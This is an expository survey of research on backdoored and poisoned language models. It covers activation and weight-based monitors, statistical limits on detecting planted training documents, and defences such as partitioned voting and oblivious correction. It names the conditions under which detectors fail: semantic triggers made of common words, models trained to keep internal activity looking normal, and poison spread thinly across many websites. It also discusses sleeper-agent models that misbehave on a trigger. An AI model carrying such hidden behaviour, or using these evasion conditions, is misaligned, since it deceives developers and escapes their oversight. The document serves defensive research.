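Practical monitors for language models mostly look for unusual activity inside the model as it handles a request. Researchers call the general problem mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary backdoor detection, which typically assumes that the trigger is a rare codeword or pattern in the input.

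In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. Each probe measures a model's activity along one direction, found by comparing its activity on contrasting sentences. The method did not transfer perfectly to other backdoors. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built similar probes for a model poisoned through human feedback. The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but they couldn't fully separate requests with the trigger from those without it.

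Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, needs no examples of the trigger. It compares the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from and picks out the directions in which they changed most. It records the range of activity along each direction in normal traffic and flags a request if any token falls outside that range. After n − 1 normal requests, the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction with probability about 2/n, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. The method uses 40 directions per layer, so for a 32-layer model this bound falls below 1% after about 256,000 requests.

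In eight of the nine combinations of trigger type and fine-tuning method tested, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on at most 0.7% of normal traffic. These rates are for the first time a trigger appears, because the range WeightWatch treats as normal then widens to include that trigger.

In the ninth, WeightWatch flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer and 67% by the time it had finished. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in normal traffic. WeightWatch did much better in a second run with different words. This fits the pattern in the theorem, although WeightWatch doesn't use relearning or voting. Semantic triggers are harder to monitor for when ordinary requests contain the trigger words, because those requests can widen the normal range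 until the trigger no longer stands out.

Results also depend on what counts as normal traffic. On five models poisoned through human feedback, an earlier detector called BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 2%, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. BEAT did better in its original evaluation, which used 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan's traffic included jailbreak attempts and other text that is harder to distinguish from a planted trigger.

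An attacker who controls training can also teach the model to keep its internal activity looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make many small random changes to the weights and record how the model's loss varies on the suspicious input and on a set of trusted examples. If the model handles the input by its usual mechanisms, the losses tend to rise and fall together. A backdoor has to work without disturbing normal answers, so the loss on an input that triggers it should respond mostly to weight changes that hardly affect the trusted examples. This is similar to Christiano and colleagues' defence, which draws a random function near the given one.

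The table gives their results for Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Each score is the probability that a triggered input looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Backdoor | Four detectors based on internal activity | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, partly learned | 0.54–0.83 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, fully learned | 0.94–0.97 | 1.000 |
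| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.982 |
| Trained to keep internal activity looking normal | 0.37–0.91 | 1.000 |

The software engineer is a semantic trigger, and on it two of the four older detectors performed close to chance and one slightly below. Functional attribution did far better, but it uses much more computing power per request and needs examples that the model is known to handle normally. Its score of 0.982 also leaves room for many errors. If the suspicion scores for normal and triggered inputs followed two bell curves of equal width, that score would put the curves about 3 standard deviations apart. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would then catch about 45% of triggered inputs.

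Other monitors watch what the model is about to write. *SpecGuard*, which tracks how often the main model accepts a draft model's proposals, missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries in its main tests, and in most of these the trigger had failed to set off the backdoor. Its false alarms came mainly from short, harmless answers. The most serious risk is that the draft model has learned the same backdoor.

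The base-rate problem is even worse when screening live requests than when filtering a corpus, because new requests keep arriving. In a service that handles a billion requests a day, a false alarm rate of 0.5% means 5 million false alarms daily. Some detectors are designed to tolerate a much higher rate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets its detector's threshold from 50 clean prompts, with a target false alarm rate of 5%.

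Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor of internal activity that takes little compute, then passing only the suspicious requests to their slower method. If each detector had a false alarm rate of 0.5% and their mistakes were independent, 25,000 false alarms a day would remain. The team expects the two detectors to make different mistakes but hasn't yet measured how different.

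## Where a hidden behaviour differs from a hidden message

The calculations so far have treated planted documents like altered pixels. The closest counterpart in steganography is what Ker calls batch steganography, in which Alice spreads a message over many images and the warden has to decide whether any of them contains part of it. Under mild conditions, the amount she can hide grows with the square root of the number of images. A developer who has to decide whether any documents in a collection were planted has the same problem as the warden, but the other parts of the comparison fit less well.

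| Hidden message | Poisoned model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, the sender | The attacker | The attacker also has to get the trigger into a later input |
| Bob, the receiver | The training process | Training follows the developer's recipe, not a code agreed with the attacker |
| Innocent covers | Honest documents | Documents copy one another and cluster by website |
| The message | A rule linking trigger to payload | Clean models contain many rules of this kind |
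| The secret key | The trigger | The trigger stays short however many documents contain it |
| The warden | The developer | The developer can change the data, the training and the model |

### A receiver that has to learn the message

Bob knows the code, so Alice can send him a lot of information with few changes. A backdoor takes about 1,000 bits to describe. In a corpus of 260 million documents, Alice could in principle send Bob that many bits just by choosing which 42 documents to alter.

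Training has no such code, so the documents have to demonstrate the behaviour often enough for many small weight updates to add up to it. Even teaching a model to produce gibberish took more than 100 demonstrations. A backdoor also has to last through whatever training the developer does next, whereas a message only has to last until Bob reads it. An attacker therefore can't just make the poison as faint as possible.

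### How strong the trace has to be

The data processing inequality sets a minimum. Suppose training on a poisoned corpus installs a particular backdoor with probability s₁, and training on an honest corpus produces the same behaviour with probability s₀. A developer who knew the trigger could test a corpus by training a model on it and trying the trigger. This test has a false alarm rate of s₀ and a miss rate of 1 − s₁, and the chi-square bound applies to it as to any other test, so

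s₁ − s₀ ≤ k · √(χ²(P1‖P0) / (2n)).

If honest training almost never produces the backdoor and the attacker wants a 90% chance of installing it, the divergence χ² must be at least 1.62 n/k². For k = 250 planted documents in a corpus of n = 260 million, that is about 6,700. The planted documents must then be at least as unusual as documents on a topic found in one honest document in 6,700. If they were indistinguishable from honest documents on a topic found in one document in 84, they could raise the chance of a backdoor by at most ten percentage points. The number of documents on that topic in an honest corpus varies by chance by far more than 250, so honest training would produce the backdoor nearly as often as training on the poisoned corpus.

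An attacker therefore can't reliably install a behaviour that honest models lack while staying in the range where the square root law guarantees concealment. For 250 documents to be enough at every corpus size, their divergence has to grow in proportion to that size, reaching about 390,000 at 15 billion documents. The documents Souly and colleagues planted easily meet this requirement. But the bound doesn't make detection practical, because this test needs the trigger and a full training run.

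Results for particular kinds of learner suggest that the trace often has to be much stronger than this minimum. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers when an attacker shifts a fixed fraction of the training examples in one direction and relabels them. They count the attack as successful if, as the training data grows, the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast as a clean model's errors. Where clean and shifted examples overlap, the model can't give the right answer for both, so the overlap has to shrink too. For normally distributed data, this requires a shift that grows as √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples.

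The highest of n clean scores grows at the same rate. When a fixed fraction of the data is poisoned, k is also far above √n, so a tester who knew the clean distribution and the direction of the shift could easily detect a successful attack.

The exception is a direction in which clean data don't vary at all. Any shift in that direction works, however small, which helps explain why image triggers too faint for people to see can succeed. But such a trigger isn't statistically hidden, because a tester who measured in that direction could detect it from a single shifted example.

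Seddik and Seddik give a formula for how large a shift a trigger must cause as the poisoned fraction shrinks. If a linear classifier gets 97.7% of clean inputs right, an attacker who poisons one in a million examples of one class and wants 90% attack success needs a trigger that shifts those examples by about 2,300 standard deviations. For a neuron that can learn a new feature, the same dilution multiplies the required shift by only about 32. Either shift would probably be obvious if measured along the right direction, since the highest of 260 million clean scores is only about 6 standard deviations.

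A single planted example can be enough to create a backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this for simple models in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, but their guarantee requires the example's size to grow roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. With 10,000 clean examples of 1,000 numbers each, the guarantee requires a planted vector about 1,400 times as long as the maximum allowed for clean examples. Much smaller planted examples worked on real data. The researchers explicitly leave detectability aside.

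A classifier also needs spare capacity to learn the extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from clean data, that a classifier can label in any combination while still labelling all clean data correctly. For linear classifiers that take 1,000 numbers as input, the capacity is at least 100 if the clean data vary in only 900 dimensions, and it can be zero if the data fill the whole space. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for the allowed triggers is at least one, and that no attack can meet their criteria if it is zero.

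The number of poisoned examples in their theorem doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, which matches the near-constant count later found in language models. But the number grows with the VC dimension, so for a large model it would be in the billions, and the theorem can't explain why 250 poisoned examples are enough. The theorem also assumes that the classifier fits every training example.

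There is some direct evidence that attackers must poison more data to conceal an attack. *Mithridates* (2023) found that models could learn a conspicuous trigger when as little as 0.005% of the training data was poisoned, whereas published attacks designed to be less noticeable needed 0.1% to 1%. Each additional requirement, such as a smaller trigger or plausible labels, weakens the signal the model has to learn.

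### The secret is short

The square root law requires a long key, because a warden could try every short one. A full-length key can choose 1,000 positions in a million bits in about e^7900 ways, so by chance many wrong sets of positions fit the data better than the right one. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has only about e^52 possibilities, and this number doesn't grow with k.

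The limit on detectors holds even if a poisoner doesn't use a long key, as long as the planted documents are at random positions. But without a long key, the poisoner loses its protection against a search.

Suppose a developer tests every possible five-token trigger by counting how often it appears in the corpus. For triggers common enough that their counts follow a bell curve, an alarm threshold of about 10 standard deviations keeps the expected number of false alarms below one, compared with 5 for a search of a million topics. The search is feasible because a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains at most 260 billion different five-token strings, and the developer can ignore any string that doesn't appear in it. A tester who has only the finished model can't narrow the search this way and has to guess the trigger.

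An attacker could try a more complicated secret, but the model then has to learn it. The models in Kaneko's experiments could learn to check for a high number at one secret position out of 16, which is a secret of only four bits. They couldn't learn the second rule, which was to multiply each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, add the results and check the remainder after division by 1,024. The weights made up a secret of 160 bits. The models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly under this rule, so they had memorised examples instead.

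The second rule, at 160 bits, was hard to learn because a nearly correct guess earns no partial credit, so gradual training makes no progress towards it. The length of the secret was not the cause, as models easily learn a fixed 75-bit string when they see the same string every time.

### Finding a conditional behaviour doesn't prove tampering

The warden can punish Alice for any hidden message, whatever its content, but a developer can't reject every conditional behaviour, because useful models have many of them. A chat model refuses some requests and answers others, and it switches to German when the user does. Souly and colleagues trained models to switch to German after a trigger. A detector that only looked for inputs that change the output language would flag both the triggered switch and the ordinary one.

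Some unwanted conditional behaviours are innocent, because training data contain many accidental correlations that models learn to rely on. Seddik and Seddik cite a 2023 argument by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor is just an unusually strong feature of the same kind as these correlations. Even deliberate poisoning can have a defensible purpose. Manoj and Blum mention Fawkes, a system that uses poisoning to protect its users' privacy, and warn that reliable defences against backdoors could break it.

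A bad rule has a fairly clear definition for a classifier. Manoj and Blum require that adding the trigger leaves the correct label unchanged, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. A language model's prompt often has no single correct answer, so someone has to specify what the model should do. Goldwasser and colleagues instead define a backdoor as a procedure that maliciously picks one of the many functions that are accurate on average. Because this definition depends on how someone chose the model, two identical models could differ in whether they have a backdoor, and no test of the models alone could show which one has it.

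Having to judge each behaviour's purpose creates another base-rate problem. If an audit finds 10,000 conditional behaviours in a clean model and mistakes one in 1,000 for a backdoor, it will report ten backdoors that don't exist. To keep the chance of any false report for that model to 5%, the audit's error rate could be no higher than about five in a million. A clean model for comparison would help by showing which behaviours are normal, but developers usually don't have one.

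### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A warden who suspects every letter can reword them all, and developers can similarly modify a whole model or dataset without first deciding whether it contains a backdoor. The simplest way is to train the model further on clean data.

Clean examples correct only the behaviour they bring out. If none of them contains the trigger or anything similar, little in the training pushes against the payload. This would explain why ordinary text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, while a hundred examples of answering German questions in English greatly reduced it. Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier work on whether backdoors survive post-training and called the findings inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoors from 2024 seemed to survive, but their larger models had trained on less text than is standard. *Sleeper Agents* found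 that larger models were more likely to keep backdoors, but those backdoors didn't come from pretraining. Hu and colleagues' more recent agent experiments did start with pretraining, and the file-path backdoor survived three clean training stages in their largest model.

Voting gives a guarantee that clean retraining lacks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and return the most popular answer. A hash function of each example's own content determines its part, so adding or removing one example affects only one classifier. At worst, that classifier moves its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. A prediction therefore can't change after k insertions or deletions if

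votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1.

If 78 of 101 models choose one answer and 15 choose the next, the gap is 63 and the prediction is safe against any 31 changes. The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

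The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. That requires at least 1,000 models, each trained on about 60 images or fewer. On the harder colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they could guarantee the predictions for half of the test images against nine insertions.

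Guaranteeing a language model's output against 250 planted documents requires at least 501 models, each trained on a separate share of the data, even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on all the data.

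*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes m clean examples to learn, a training set of n examples can tolerate only about n/m poisoned ones. Voting achieves this to within a constant factor if each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible, which suggests that no defence can do much better.

The guarantee assumes that one document can control a whole model, but in the experiments even 100 failed to install the gibberish backdoor. If a developer divided the corpus into ten parts and trained a model on each, 250 planted documents would put only about 25 in each part. If each model took 250 documents to compromise, an attacker would need 1,500 to control six of the ten, even if they could choose which part each document went into, and about 2,500 if the hash spread them evenly. Planting ten times as many documents raises the bound on total relative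 entropy a hundredfold, so voting also makes the poison easier to detect.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted voting to fine-tuned language models, where one changed token can alter everything after it. They also asked how many changes it would take to force a particular harmful output. In the example of 101 models, 32 changes could make the runner-up win, but it would take about 40 to make an answer with no votes win. Against practical backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Training takes little more compute than usual, but every model has to run for every answer. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

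Removing a hidden behaviour can be as hard as detecting it. Manoj and Blum prove that, for a learner who knows the set of possible triggers, training a classifier that resists them all is nearly equivalent to filtering out enough of the poisoned examples. A method for either task gives a method for the other if the poisoned examples are a small enough share of the data.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* takes a different route, correcting the answers of a finished model by using what the defender knows about the task. Subtracting two random queries works for some linear functions, but one of the queries may fall outside the range of valid inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with a geometric method:

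1. Starting from the input in question, pick two other points on a straight line through it, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly random.
2. Ask the model for its answers at those two points, and extend the line through the answers back to the original input.
3. Repeat this several times and take the median.

The attacker may have chosen the original input but did not choose the random points, and the model is accurate at most of those. The result is therefore nearly the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. Averaging over inputs close to the original is a common defence against small malicious changes, but it would not give this protection because the attacker could corrupt the model's outputs on all of those inputs.

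The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, but extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 dimensions, the basic version guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the model is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. The basic version also requires the true relationship to be nearly linear. Goldwasser and colleagues have versions for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, but none for open-ended text.

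### Documents come in clusters

The square root law for a corpus assumes independent documents, but web pages contain text copied from one another. Ker conjectured in 2010 that the law holds whenever dependence fades exponentially with distance, as it does between pixels. On the web, distance is a poor guide to dependence, because the same press release can appear on hundreds of unrelated sites.

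Suppose instead that documents come in independent clusters of identical copies. The variance of a topic count then grows by a factor

g = average squared cluster size / average cluster size,

which is the size of the cluster that a random document belongs to, on average. The share of documents an attacker can safely plant is the same as in a corpus of n/g independent documents, so n/g is the effective size.

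A few large clusters can account for most of this factor. If 99% of documents are unique and 1% belong to clusters of 1,000 copies, g is about 11, and a corpus of 260 million documents has an effective size of only 24 million. For a topic that appears in one document in 10,000, if its documents cluster in the same way, the smallest number of planted documents that a developer can detect with 5% errors rises from about 530 to about 1,760. Removing duplicates would bring this number back to about 530 and shrink the corpus by only about 1%.

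Documents can have this effect without being copies. Suppose each website has 1,000 pages, and mentions of the topic on any two pages of the same site have a correlation of 0.01. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, which is again about 11, and removing duplicates doesn't reduce it.

If clusters stay below some fixed size as the corpus grows, the number of documents an attacker can safely plant still grows as √n, with a larger constant. If the largest clusters grow in proportion to the corpus, the effective size of the corpus stops growing, and the share an attacker can hide no longer shrinks.

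Planting many pages on one site can also expose the attacker. If a topic appears in one document in 10,000, a site with 1,000 pages would be expected to have about 0.1 pages on it, so a developer who counted the pages on that topic at each site would easily notice 250 planted on one. Spread over 250 sites, they would add only one page to each. Removing near-duplicates would also reduce 250 pages written from one template to a single page, but it wouldn't catch the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, because they had little in common besides the trigger.
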